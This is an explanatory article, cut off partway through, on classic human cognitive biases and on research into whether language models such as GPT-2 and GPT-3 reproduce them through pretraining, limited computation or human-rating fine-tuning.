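# Human Cognitive Biases in Language Models and Their Bearing on AI Safety

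## How human intuition goes wrong, and how a language model is trained

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement or choice from a stated norm of logic, probability or consistency. Psychologists have catalogued these biases in people since the 1970s. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text that people wrote and ratings that people gave, so they may have picked up some human errors. This matters for AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, because people now let these models make judgements they used to make themselves, such as which evidence to trust or whether a plan is still worth pursuing.

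A short puzzle shows how intuition can go wrong. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Nearly everyone first thinks of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. If the ball costs x dollars, the bat costs x + 1.00, so 2x + 1.00 = 1.10 and x = 0.05, or 5 cents.

In his Nobel Prize lecture, *Maps of Bounded Rationality* (2002), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman reported that half of 93 Princeton students and 56% of 293 University of Michigan students got the puzzle wrong. The figures came from Shane Frederick, who later built a three-question test around the puzzle. In *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (2005), Frederick gave the test to 3,428 people, mostly American undergraduates. A third got no question right, and only 17% got all three. Even at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology,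 the best-scoring site, fewer than half did.

Poor arithmetic does not explain why people get the bat-and-ball problem wrong. They do far better on a similar problem, in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents together and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel, although the algebra is the same and the numbers are harder. No tempting answer comes to mind there, so people calculate. On answer sheets for the bat-and-ball problem, Frederick found "10 cents" crossed out beside "5 cents", but never the reverse. People who answered 10 cents mostly did not realize the problem was tricky. They guessed that 92% of other people would solve it, while those who answered correctly guessed 62%.

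### Heuristics and biases

Kahneman and Amos Tversky had been collecting errors like this since around 1970. They attributed them to heuristics, mental shortcuts that let people answer hard questions with little effort and are usually good enough. For example, people judging distance assume that a blurred object is far away. This usually works, but in fog it makes objects seem farther away than they are. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) described similar shortcuts for judging probability. With the availability heuristic, people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. With the representativeness heuristic, they judge how likely a person is to belong to a group by how closely that person resembles its typical member.

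People who judge by representativeness ignore how large the group is. In one experiment, subjects read personality sketches said to come from a pool of 100 engineers and lawyers. Some were told that the pool held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others were told the reverse. By Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, the odds that a given sketch described an engineer should have differed between the two sets of subjects by a factor of (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4. Their answers were nearly the same. Subjects who saw no sketch used the proportions correctly, but those who read a deliberately uninformative sketch put the chance at one half regardless of the pool's makeup.

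Anchoring is the tendency of a number or item seen first to pull later judgements toward it. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it showed, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw a 10 and 45% among people who saw a 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect. The anchor can also come from a person's own unfinished calculation. High-school students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among those who saw 8×7×6×5×4×3×2×1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Both groups seem to have multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted too little.

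A framing effect is a change of choice caused by rewording options that are logically the same. *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) gives the standard example, in which a disease threatens 600 lives and officials must choose between two programmes. In one version, the first programme saves 200 people for certain, and the second is a gamble with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of 152 respondents, 72% chose the certain option. Another 155 people read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths. In that version, 400 people would die under the first programme, while the gamble carried a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In this group, 78% chose the gamble.

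In a second problem from the same paper, most respondents made a choice that taste for risk can't justify, because another option was better for anyone who prefers more money to less. Respondents made two decisions together. They chose between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. The most popular pair, chosen by 73%, was the sure gain and the risky loss. Together, these amount to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The pair that only 3% chose amounts to a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whether the person wins or loses. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the combined totals to 86 other people, all of them chose the better pair. They explain such choices with prospect theory, which holds that people value outcomes as gains or losses from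 a reference point, feel losses more sharply than gains, and tend to avoid risk over gains and seek it over losses.

The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging "A and B" to be more probable than "A" alone. It can never be more probable, because every case of both is also a case of A. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a fictional woman named Linda, who was 31, single and outspoken, had studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and had marched against nuclear power. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second. Linda's description fits a feminist but not a bank teller, so the added detail makes the second option resemble her more, even though it lowers the probability.

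The result surprised the experimenters, and much of the paper describes their attempts to eliminate the error. One possible explanation was that readers took "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who is not a feminist". A new group of 119 therefore rated each statement separately on a nine-point scale, which gives no reason for that reading, and 82% still rated the conjunction higher. When the plain option was reworded as a bank teller "whether or not" she is a feminist, 57% still made the error. When people were asked which statement they would bet $10 on, 56% chose the conjunction. Statistical training helped in one format only. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error on the rating scale, but when doctoral students in decision science ranked a longer list that included both statements, 85% put the conjunction above the plain option. Practising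 physicians made the same mistake about combinations of symptoms 91% of the time.

Belief bias and confirmation bias also recur in tests of language models. *Belief bias* is judging an argument valid because its conclusion is believable, or invalid because it is not. For example, many people accept the argument "All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers." The conclusion does not follow, because the same reasoning would show that goldfish are flowers. Thompson and colleagues (2018) note that telling people to reason logically raises accuracy only among those with high cognitive capacity. *Confirmation bias* is seeking or favouring evidence that fits a belief already held, as when a doctor orders only the tests that could support a first diagnosis.

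The *sunk-cost effect* is the tendency to persist with a failing course of action because of what has already been spent on it. The money is gone whatever the person chooses now, so only future costs and benefits should count. Tversky and Kahneman illustrated a closely related effect with an imagined gambler who has lost $140 before the last race and is considering a $10 bet on a long shot. The bet is poor on its own merits, but a gambler who is still counting the day's losses sees it as a chance to break even. Consistent with this, long shots are most popular in the last race.

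People can make all of these errors without wanting a particular answer. Tversky and Kahneman said explicitly that they were not describing wishful thinking, and several of the effects they found persisted when people were rewarded for correct answers. Motivated reasoning, which is reasoning steered toward a wanted or rewarded conclusion, is different, although in practice it can be hard to distinguish from confirmation bias.

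### Two systems, and the doubts about them

The dual-process account tries to explain why people who can do the algebra still answer 10 cents. It divides human thought into a fast, intuitive mode, System 1, and a slow, deliberate mode, System 2. In Kahneman's version, System 1 is automatic, effortless and associative, while System 2 is serial, effortful and able to follow rules. System 2 also monitors System 1's output, but only loosely. The answer "10 cents" comes to mind automatically and seems about right, so System 2 accepts it without checking. On this view, a bias requires both a misleading intuition and a failure to catch it, and the remedy is to think longer.

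The account fits a good deal of older evidence. People who give the correct answers tend to take longer and score higher on ability tests, and time pressure or a distracting memory task often makes answers worse. But the effects are smaller than the theory suggests. *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2023) cites a large study by Lawson, Larrick and Soll in which such constraints lowered accuracy only from 62% to 52% across a range of classic bias tasks. Apparently, most people who could get the answers right could do so without much deliberation.

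In a more direct test, participants answer each problem twice, first under a deadline and often while holding something else in memory, then with unlimited time. De Neys reports that people who finish with the right answer, 5 cents, have often given it already in the first few seconds. The standard account predicts that they would begin with 10 cents and then correct themselves, but such deliberate correction is rare. *The smart intuitor*, which used the same design, found that cognitive capacity correlated at 0.44 with correct first answers and at only 0.22 with the tendency to correct a wrong one. People with higher cognitive capacity therefore seem mainly to have better intuitions. Researchers have since applied the method to other errors. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people say two, forgetting that it was Noah. *Moses illusions, fast and slow* (Beucler,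 2025) concluded from three experiments that the dual-process explanation of this slip also needs revision.

De Neys also raises a logical problem. If System 2 activates when it detects a conflict between System 1's answer and its own, it must already have been active to produce that answer. De Neys concedes that the empirical evidence leaves a loophole. Nobody can prove that a participant did no deliberating in those first seconds, since the theory does not specify how many seconds of thought count as deliberation.

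Other critics doubt that there are two systems at all. Evans and Stanovich (2013), who defend a version of the theory, open their review with quotations from critics, including Magda Osman's conclusion that the evidence is "consistent with single-system accounts". In *The Insidious Number Two*, Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) argue that a process can be unconscious, efficient, unintentional or uncontrollable, but nobody has shown that these properties occur together. Sorting thought into two types, they say, therefore assumes what needs proof. Defenders replied that the theory needs only one defining feature. Melnikoff and Bargh answered that a feature correlated with nothing else predicts nothing, which seems right, though the defenders do list several correlated features in their own writings. *Metareasoning*, a 2025 review, keeps the narrower definition, in which Type 1 processes run by themselves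 once triggered and make little demand on working memory, while Type 2 processes need working memory. It adds that Type 2 thinking can also produce biases when someone applies the wrong method.

The usual wrong answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle may even come from deliberate calculation rather than intuition. *Precise/not precise (PNP)*, a 2020 paper on identifying thought processes from the spread of people's errors, points out that nearly all wrong answers to the puzzle are exactly 10 cents. Intuitive estimates usually scatter, so the same wrong figure from most people looks more like a correct calculation of the wrong problem, $1.10 minus $1.00, that they never checked. If so, the error persists because people don't check their answer, and more thinking of the same kind would not fix it.

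The loose contrast between answers that come to people at once and answers they work out is still useful, but working an answer out doesn't guarantee that it will be better.

### When an error may be sensible

A bias is a departure from a stated norm, so people can dispute whether something is a bias by disputing the norm. The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has done so for decades. He argues that many supposed biases are sensible responses to the environments people live in, and that they look foolish in the laboratory because experiments remove the conditions that made them work. For example, someone who has heard of only one of two foreign cities might guess that it is the larger. This rule is crude, but it is often right because people talk more about big cities.

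For the Linda problem, the argument is that the question's wording is ambiguous. "Probable" in ordinary English can mean plausible or well supported, and a listener assumes that a speaker who gives details about Linda means them to be used. Asking how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers, and how many are feminist bank tellers, removes the ambiguity and most of the errors, as Tversky and Kahneman had already reported. But wording probably accounts for only part of the 85% error rate, given their other controls. In the $10 bet, which never mentioned probability, more than half of the respondents still chose the conjunction. Of 62 physicians asked whether they had read a listed symptom as the patient's only one, 60 said no.

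Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, who work on computational models of the mind, take a middle position that they call resource-rational analysis. Thinking takes time and effort, so they judge a mind by how well it uses its limited resources rather than by whether it reaches the perfect answer. Such a mind should choose the available strategy with the greatest expected benefit after subtracting the time and effort it takes. On this view, anchoring results from limiting computation. Suppose a person starts from the number at hand and adjusts it toward a better estimate in small steps. Each step takes effort and improves the estimate by less than the one before, so at some point the next step is not worth taking. A person who stops there will, on average, be left somewhat short of the truth, on the side of the anchor.

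The account's main advantage over simply calling people sensible is that it makes predictions. When the stakes are higher, people should take more steps away from the anchor and so show less anchoring. The simplest version of this prediction is hard to reconcile with the wheel of fortune experiment, where payment made no difference. A defender has to add an assumption, such as that people given an arbitrary number do not know which way to move from it. The account also risks excusing every error, because one can nearly always find some demand on time or effort that makes the error optimal. Even a shortcut that saves effort and suits everyday stakes can be ruinous when the stakes are unusual.

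### How a language model is made and used

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The capital of France is", a good model gives "Paris" nearly all of the probability.

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, teaches the model to do this. Developers feed the model an enormous body of text, and at each position the training procedure compares the model's prediction with the token that came next. The penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token. It is near zero if the model was confident and right, and large if the model was confident and wrong. The procedure then slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that would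 have lowered the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The penalty doesn't measure truth, so if writers commonly make a certain mistake in a certain context, a model that predicts the mistake scores better than one that does not.

The result is a base model, which has been pretrained but not yet tuned further. Software generates text from it by sampling, which means drawing one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adding it to the text, and running the model again on the longer text. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If the network gives token i a raw score zᵢ, the chance of drawing it is proportional to exp(zᵢ/T), so a temperature T near zero almost always yields the top-scoring token, and a higher T spreads the probability more evenly across tokens. Because one model can answer the same question differently on different runs,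 a careful experimenter asks many times and reports how often each answer appears, much as a psychologist reports the percentage of a group that gave each answer.

A base model continues text, so it does not reliably answer questions and may follow one with several more. Instruction tuning fixes this with further training on examples of requests and good responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, then trains the model toward responses that human raters prefer. Usually, raters see two responses to the same request and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each response a score r such that the chance of a rater preferring A to B grows with r(A) − r(B). The language model then responds to new requests, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the model's behaviour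 before this stage. The model can therefore pick up raters' preferences, including any preference for answers that sound right but aren't.

Without instructions to reason first, a model may answer a puzzle in its first token, after one pass through the network. It can also write out intermediate steps, each of which becomes part of the text it uses to predict the next. Users found that they could get a model to do this by asking. Developers later built reasoning models, which they train to write out their reasoning before answering, largely by rewarding correct final answers to mathematics and programming problems that a computer can check. Many researchers have compared the immediate answer to intuition and the written-out one to deliberation.

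### Three meanings of "bias"

The word "bias" appears often in writing about AI, usually in a sense other than the psychologist's. In news coverage and law it mostly means social prejudice, as when a model scores a job application lower because the applicant has a woman's name. In statistics it means the difference between an estimator's average result and the true value, E[θ̂] − θ. Statistical bias need not involve prejudice or faulty reasoning. For example, a bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too heavy is biased in this sense.

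A cognitive bias is a judgement's departure from a norm of reasoning, whoever it favours. A model that scores an application higher because it read that one first shows a cognitive bias, even if the order was random and no group lost by it on average. A single answer can involve both a cognitive bias and a stereotype. Subjects who judged a quiet, tidy man to be a librarian were relying on a stereotype, but the error Tversky and Kahneman recorded was that they ignored how far farmers outnumber librarians.

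## Why human errors might carry over: the comparison drawn from 2019 to 2021

Bloggers writing about GPT-2 were among the first people to compare language models with human intuition. GPT-2, a base model that OpenAI announced in February 2019, had learned from 8 million web pages. Given an opening line, it could continue for several paragraphs in the style of a news report, a fantasy novel or a student's homework. In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, a critical essay in The Gradient, the psychologist Gary Marcus granted that the model's sentences often looked as if a person had written them.

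### Autopilot, dreams and System 1

In *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*, Sarah Constantin (2019) found that GPT-2's writing samples all looked normal when she skimmed them but stopped making sense when she concentrated. In one, scientists name some unicorns after their distinctive horn, and the next sentence gives them four horns. In another, the morning mist clears and the day turns to dusk. A few of her acquaintances found nothing wrong even when they looked for flaws. She concluded that GPT-2 could pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person, "against humans on autopilot".

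Constantin also made a claim about how people write and talk, which matters more here than her claim about readers. She quoted the economist Robin Hanson, who noticed while grading essays that the typical student learns which words go together and not much else. When the answer to an exam question that sounds right differs from the one that follows from understanding, most students get it wrong. The bat-and-ball problem has the same structure. In a reply to a commenter, Constantin wrote that unfocused people are probably doing something very similar to what a bot does.

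Her evidence was mostly personal. She had interviewed job applicants who all seemed bright in conversation, but most could not solve a simple maths problem. Several commenters said they could easily tell such people apart, and she accepted that she had probably overgeneralized from her own experience. Failing to notice nonsense while skimming is also weak evidence about how people produce sentences.

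A week earlier, Scott Alexander (2019), in *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?*, had made a bolder claim about mechanism. He argued that the brain is largely a prediction machine, which guesses what it will sense next and adjusts when the guess is wrong, and that this is why readers can finish "I'm going to the restaurant to get a bite to" before thinking about it. GPT-2 also predicts what comes next, so Alexander concluded that it does something like what the brain does. He thought the closest match was the dreaming brain, which goes on predicting with no senses to correct it. GPT-2's samples do read like dreams, as in a battle scene where Gimli the dwarf is in the thick of the fighting but has not taken part in it.

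Alexander admitted that he did not understand some of the neuroscience, and he also offered a duller explanation, that bad prediction machines may all sound like this. That seems safer, because it would explain the dreamlike text without assuming that GPT-2 and a brain have anything in common except that both predict.

A machine learning researcher objected that GPT-2 was only a statistical pattern matcher that blended up the internet. Alexander answered that the same was true of people. *Against LLM Reductionism*, a later forum essay that quotes the exchange, points out that people mean different things by "just" pattern matching, so the two sides may not disagree about any fact. But Marcus used it to make a specific claim, that these systems have no internal model of the world. The essay counters this claim with an experiment in which researchers trained a network on records of the board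 game Othello. They found a representation of the board inside the network, and when they altered it, the network's predicted moves changed to match.

The debate continues in Sean Carroll's podcast interview *Chandra Sripada on How LLMs and Humans Are Cognitive Cousins* (2026), where Sripada, a philosopher and psychiatry professor, argues that language models think more like humans than most people suppose.

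Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers), made the comparison in Kahneman's terms. In his keynote at the NeurIPS conference in December 2019, *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning*, one slide listed "Current DL" under System 1 and "Future DL" under System 2. He gave the example of a driver who can hold a conversation while steering through a familiar neighbourhood but has to read the signs and think in a strange city. Bengio argued that deep learning handled familiar conditions well but made stupid mistakes when conditions changed, and that bigger networks alone would not fix this. He wanted networks that could attend to a few high-level concepts at a time and reason with them in sequence, without going back to hand-written rules. Andrew Ng, the former head of Google Brain, had suggested in 2016 that AI can probably automate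 any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second of thought, a related rule of thumb quoted in TechTalks' report of the talk, *System 2 deep learning* (2019).

Bengio sorted tasks by how people do them. The conference abstract describes System 1 tasks as those that humans do intuitively and unconsciously, which leaves open whether a network doing the same task would make the same errors. The label also fits language models awkwardly, because his slide calls System 1 non-linguistic and GPT-2 worked only with language. Both Bengio and Constantin thought that machine learning in 2019 mostly could not do deliberate reasoning. Reasoning models, which are networks of broadly the same kind, now do a good deal of it.

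None of this was yet a claim about cognitive biases in the psychologist's sense. The GPT-2 samples contained mistakes that are not typical of humans, such as losing track within a sentence of how many horns a unicorn has. Expecting a model to show anchoring or the conjunction fallacy requires a reason why it would acquire those particular errors.

### Four ways an error could get in

The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) names three causes of cognitive biases in models: errors in the pretraining text, features of the network's design, and biased human raters. The limit on how much a network can compute before it answers is one of these design features. Models may also learn biases from the many texts that discuss them. These explanations are compatible but lead to different predictions.

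The simplest reason human errors might carry over is that the model imitates mistakes in its pretraining text. Suppose 70% of the passages comparable to a given prompt continue with the wrong answer and 30% with the right one. If the model assigns probability q to the wrong answer, its average pretraining loss is −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q), which is smallest at q = 0.7. A perfect predictor sampled at temperature 1 therefore makes the mistake 70% of the time, as often as the writers do.

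A lower temperature makes the error more frequent. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 0.5, the wrong answer's 0.7 becomes 0.49 and the other answer's 0.3 becomes 0.09, so the wrong answer comes up 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09) of the time, or about 84%. If the software always chooses the most likely answer, the wrong answer comes up 100% of the time.

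By the same arithmetic, a model makes a minority's error less often than people do. If 40% of the passages contain the mistake, a perfect predictor makes it about 31% of the time at T = 0.5 and never when the software always picks the most likely answer. An experimenter who uses that last setting could find a model far more biased than people on one problem and perfectly rational on the next, although in both cases the model has learned only how often people go wrong.

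A model that predicts text well uses the whole prompt, so it should make fewer reasoning mistakes after text that resembles a statistics textbook than after text that resembles an argument in a comment thread. Imitation can also produce a framing effect even if no individual writer in the training text is inconsistent. In the disease problem, different people answered the two versions. A model that had learned separately how people respond to talk of lives saved and to talk of deaths would reproduce the gap between their answers. If imitation is the main cause, base models should already show the biases, and larger models, which predict text better, should come closer to the human error rate.

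Limited computation is the reason that best fits the comparison with System 1. A network that must answer in the next token has a fixed number of layers to work with, however hard the question is. It may have to rely on the answer most strongly associated with the question's wording, as a person does when answering at once. Antikythera's *Generality*, a chapter of an online book on intelligence, reports that chatbots tend to take human-like shortcuts when they answer immediately. If this explanation is right, errors could appear even in a model trained on text free of mistakes. They should become rarer in larger networks and when the model can write out its steps.

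One problem with the comparison is that a single pass through a network can do more than associate. *Against LLM Reductionism* describes a tiny network trained to add numbers on a scale that wraps round to zero at 113, like a clock with 113 hours. It first memorized its training examples and did badly on new ones. Much later in training, it suddenly got nearly all the new ones right, because it had found a general method that turns addition into rotation around a circle. So a shortage of computation makes shortcuts likely, but whether a network takes one also depends on what its training rewarded.

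The other problem is that a model's shortcuts need not be human ones. Song and colleagues point out that in the standard design each token can draw only on the tokens before it, which may make a model prone to order effects regardless of its training text. This could look like anchoring on the first item in a list, but the cause would have no counterpart in people. The resource-rational account of anchoring doesn't carry over neatly either. A network answering in one token does the same amount of computation for an easy question as for a hard one, so it doesn't decide when to stop adjusting.

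Human ratings could add errors later in training if raters find a wrong answer more convincing than the right one, and training can amplify the raters' preference. Under the usual formula for the reward model, the chance that a rater prefers A to B is 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))), where r is the score. If 70% of raters prefer the wrong answer, it scores higher than the right one by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If the penalty for moving away from the language model's earlier behaviour has strength β, then at the mathematical optimum training multiplies the model's original odds of giving the wrong answer by exp(0.85/β). A model that began at even odds ends up wrong 84% of the time if β is 0.5, and more than 99.9% of the time if β is 0.1.

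That calculation assumes that raters fall for the error while looking at both answers. Someone who sees "5 cents" with a worked explanation next to "10 cents" may well notice the mistake, and then the ratings would reduce the bias. This explanation therefore predicts that biases will be weaker in the base model than in the tuned one, and will appear mainly where the wrong answer still looks good beside the right one, as is likely with belief bias. GPT-2 was never tuned on human ratings, so the early comparisons did not consider this explanation.

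Texts about biases complicate the comparison between human and model errors. The Linda problem appears in many articles, usually with the answer and an explanation. A model that has learned from them may solve the problem in its original wording but fail when the names and story change. The articles could also teach the error, because many of them report that most people choose the feminist bank teller. A prompt that resembles the transcript of a psychology experiment might therefore lead a model to give that answer. A model that can define the conjunction fallacy can still commit it, as the doctoral students in decision science did.

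The explanations lead to different predictions about model size. If limited computation causes a bias, the bias should shrink as models get larger, so a bias that grows suggests imitation. But larger models also remember more of the articles that explain the famous problems, so an improvement on those problems could come from memory. To separate the causes properly, researchers have to change one stage of training at a time.

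### An early experiment on model size

Jan Hendrik Kirchner, a doctoral student in computational neuroscience who posted as Jan, tried varying only model size. He had looked for research on cognitive biases in language models and found none, although he found plenty on social prejudice. He described his experiment on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, and released a recording, *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models. Audio version*, in April 2022.

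The experiment used five models, OpenAI's original GPT and four sizes of GPT-2, with between 110 million and 1.5 billion parameters. Each model continued a prompt by 50 tokens many times, and software scored the results by looking for keywords or estimating how positive the text was. Kirchner also ran a second version of each prompt meant to reduce the bias. For judgements of people and of one's own ability, this version began with the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bias and the words "I am trying to avoid this bias."

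The clearest result concerned the halo effect, in which a good impression of one trait spills over into judgements of others. Given a favourable description of a person, the models tended to write favourably about that person's character. Larger models wrote in a more extreme tone, and the warning made no difference. Kirchner's simple explanation was that internet text usually keeps a consistent tone, so a model that does the same predicts better. He suggested that the halo effect in people might have an equally simple cause, although psychologists usually explain it in terms of much more elaborate thinking. One could test this by asking people to guess the "personality" of attractive and unattractive objects.

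If the models were imitating human text, we would expect the effect to grow with model size, as it did. But the scoring measured the tone of a passage, and a model can continue in a cheerful tone without judging anyone's character. It also isn't obvious that the model broke any norm. If people who write about someone's good looks usually go on to praise them, the model predicted the text correctly.

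On the Linda problem, the models at first seemed to avoid the fallacy, because they strongly preferred the plain "bank teller". When Kirchner swapped the two options, they preferred the feminist bank teller, which showed that they were choosing whichever option came first. If he had tested only the first ordering, he could have wrongly reported that small language models reason about probability better than 85% of undergraduates. This prompt also produced more unusable answers than any other. In an informal trial, a model with six billion parameters did give the right answer with a suitable explanation, but Kirchner noted that both the answer and the explanation are easy to find online.

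Two further tests were hard to interpret. People of all abilities tend to rate themselves somewhat above average, and the models' average ratings of their own ability were likewise about the same at every model size. But the individual ratings were spread almost evenly over the whole scale, so random numbers would have given the same result.

The other test was a logic question: all bears are white where there is always snow, there is always snow in Novaya Zemlya, so what colour are the bears there? The models answered "white" more than half the time, and larger ones did better. But they could have answered correctly without using logic, because the word "white" is in the question and bears in snowy places really are white. To separate logic from belief, Kirchner proposed a version in which all bears are green where there is always sunshine, which would in effect test for belief bias. He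 expected models to do badly on it.

The experiment was a small project, and its author listed several weaknesses, including the use of wording that anyone could find online. A commenter suggested also testing longer prompts unrelated to bias, since any extra text might change the answers. All five models were base models, which limits what the results can show about chatbots. In a much later comment, Kirchner argued that heavy training after pretraining creates new circuitry rather than only strengthening or weakening what was there. If so, a bias in a base model might disappear from the chatbot built on it, and new ones might appear.

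### Where the comparison is weak

A language model's lack of a body is a poor guide to which human cognitive effects it will lack. Song and colleagues report the view that people develop basic mental abilities by pursuing goals in a physical and social world, while models learn passively from text. This suggests that models would lack effects that depend on having a body. But in *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*, Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (2023) found two such effects in GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. One was the SNARC effect, an association of small numbers with the left and large numbers with the right, which psychologists usually detect by timing people's left- and right-hand responses. The other was the size congruity effect, in which the printed size of a digit interferes with judging its value. Text evidently carries traces of bodily habits. GPT-3 showed no anchoring, however,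 even though that effect requires neither hands nor eyes.

The lack of emotions may matter more. In prospect theory, several human errors come from the pain of losing. A model has no money to lose, and nobody has shown that anything in it works like that pain. If it still persists with a failing plan, it may have learned the pattern from stories and business reports in which people persist. We could then expect the tendency to depend much more on how the situation is described than on how much is really at stake.

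Human minds were also shaped by evolution. *Against LLM Reductionism* notes that selection for reproduction gave people drives such as family loyalty and the desire for prestige, whereas models are trained to predict the next token. Its author suspects that what happens inside models is little like human thought. But the essay also describes a thought experiment in which chimpanzees are bred for a trillion years, and only those that best predict the next word of human internet text reproduce. Early generations might favour common words such as "the". Later ones would need grammar, then facts, and eventually detailed knowledge of the people who wrote the texts, including, one might add, of their mistakes. The chimpanzees would acquire this knowledge in a completely different way from us, and could predict our errors without sharing our drives.

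The last difference is the quantity of data. TechTalks quotes Bengio as saying that machines need much more data than people do to learn a task, and gives the example of an OpenAI system that needed 45,000 years' worth of play to beat the world champions at the video game Dota. Some human shortcuts make sense because a person has seen so little. The availability heuristic, for example, relies on one person's small and patchy memory, and a model trained on millions of pages doesn't need it. But those pages cover what people chose to write about, and people write far more about plane crashes than about diabetes. The model could overestimate the same dangers as a person does, for a different reason, and more text of the same kind wouldn't correct the error.

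## The first psychological tests of language models, 2022 to 2023

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the largest model in Kirchner's experiment. It could usually answer questions, so researchers could give it psychological tests more or less as written, and several groups did so in 2022.

### GPT-3 as an experimental subject

Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, tested the model with methods used to study people. They began with twelve short scenarios, many of them from famous experiments, and set the temperature to zero so that each scenario produced one fixed answer. GPT-3 got six right, and its six wrong answers were all mistakes that people commonly make. It chose the feminist bank teller in the Linda problem and gave the tempting wrong answer to all three questions in Frederick's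 test. It judged that a large and a small hospital would have about the same number of days on which over 60% of newborns were boys, although percentages vary more in small samples. When choosing a medical test to tell two illnesses apart, it made the common mistake of picking one that would probably come back positive if the leading diagnosis was right, even though another test would separate the illnesses better.

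GPT-3 also solved two problems that most people get wrong. In the first, it estimated the probable colour of a taxi in an accident and took account of how few of the city's taxis were blue, which people tend to ignore. The second was the *Wason selection task*. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the subject must say which ones to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one face has an even number on the other. Most people choose A and 4. GPT-3 chose A and 7, which is correct because only a vowel paired with an odd number can break the rule.

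Binz and Schulz counted an answer as human-like if it was either correct or a common human mistake. All twelve of GPT-3's answers met this standard, six of them correct and six of them mistakes. A model that answered every question correctly would also have scored twelve, so only the six mistakes are evidence that GPT-3 resembles people. That evidence is weak, because GPT-3's training data probably included some of these scenarios or similar ones.

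Small changes of wording strengthened that suspicion. When Binz and Schulz listed the cards as 4, 7, A and K, GPT-3 chose A and K. When they wrote that "the bat costs $1.00 more than the bat", it still answered 10 cents. A hurried person might miss that slip too, as people miss the one about Moses. But when they stated that 15% of the taxis were blue and 85% green, GPT-3 put the chance that the taxi was black at 20%, which hardly any person would do. Binz and Schulz recalled Clever Hans, a horse whose apparent arithmetic impressed sixteen leading academics in 1904, until an investigator showed that it was reacting to the people watching it.

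Binz and Schulz therefore moved on to longer tasks that a program newly generated. On 13,000 choices between gambles, GPT-3 did better than chance but worse than people. They then repeated the comparisons behind prospect theory, each of which pairs two versions of a choice. If GPT-3 picks a given option with probability p₁ in one version and p₂ in the other, the difference is measured by the log odds ratio, log([p₁/(1 − p₁)] / [p₂/(1 − p₂)]). This is zero when the two probabilities are equal, and they chose the signs so that a positive value meant a shift in the same direction as people's.

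GPT-3 showed three of the six biases tested. It had a framing effect, it preferred certain outcomes even when they were slightly worse on average, and it gave more weight to the difference between a 1% and a 2% chance than to the difference between 41% and 42%. It did not switch, as people do, from avoiding risk over gains to seeking it over losses. Prospect theory explains framing effects by this switch, so GPT-3's framing effect may have had a different cause, such as separately learned responses to talk of gains and talk of losses.

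The results also fit poorly with the idea that GPT-3 was a pure System 1 thinker. It gave the intuitive answer to every reflection question, but it seemed to deliberate in a game about trading with aliens for treasure. In the game, it chose between two spaceships, each of which flew to its own usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet 30% of the time. If a ship strays to the other planet and the trade pays off, a player acting from habit picks the same ship again, while a player who plans ahead picks the other ship, which is more likely to go to that planet. Over 200 simulated games, GPT-3 became less likely to repeat its choice after such a win, as a planner would, whereas people show a mixture of habit and planning.

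GPT-3 did well in a repeated choice between two slot machines, losing less through poor choices than people did. But unlike people, it did not try the less familiar machine more often when it had more rounds left to benefit from doing so. It also failed a test of causal reasoning about substances in wine casks, because it made the same predictions whichever substance caused the other.

In the journal version, published the next year, Binz and Schulz (2023) reworded the tasks and found that these results mostly held. One exception was that GPT-3 became more likely to stay with the option it had seen most often when the task described investment funds instead of slot machines.

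### Believable conclusions

In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning*, Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues (2022) wrote new logic problems to avoid relying on famous test questions. They kept the logical form of each problem fixed and changed only its subject matter, so that the content agreed with common knowledge, contradicted it or consisted of made-up words. They mainly tested Chinchilla, a base model from DeepMind with 70 billion parameters.

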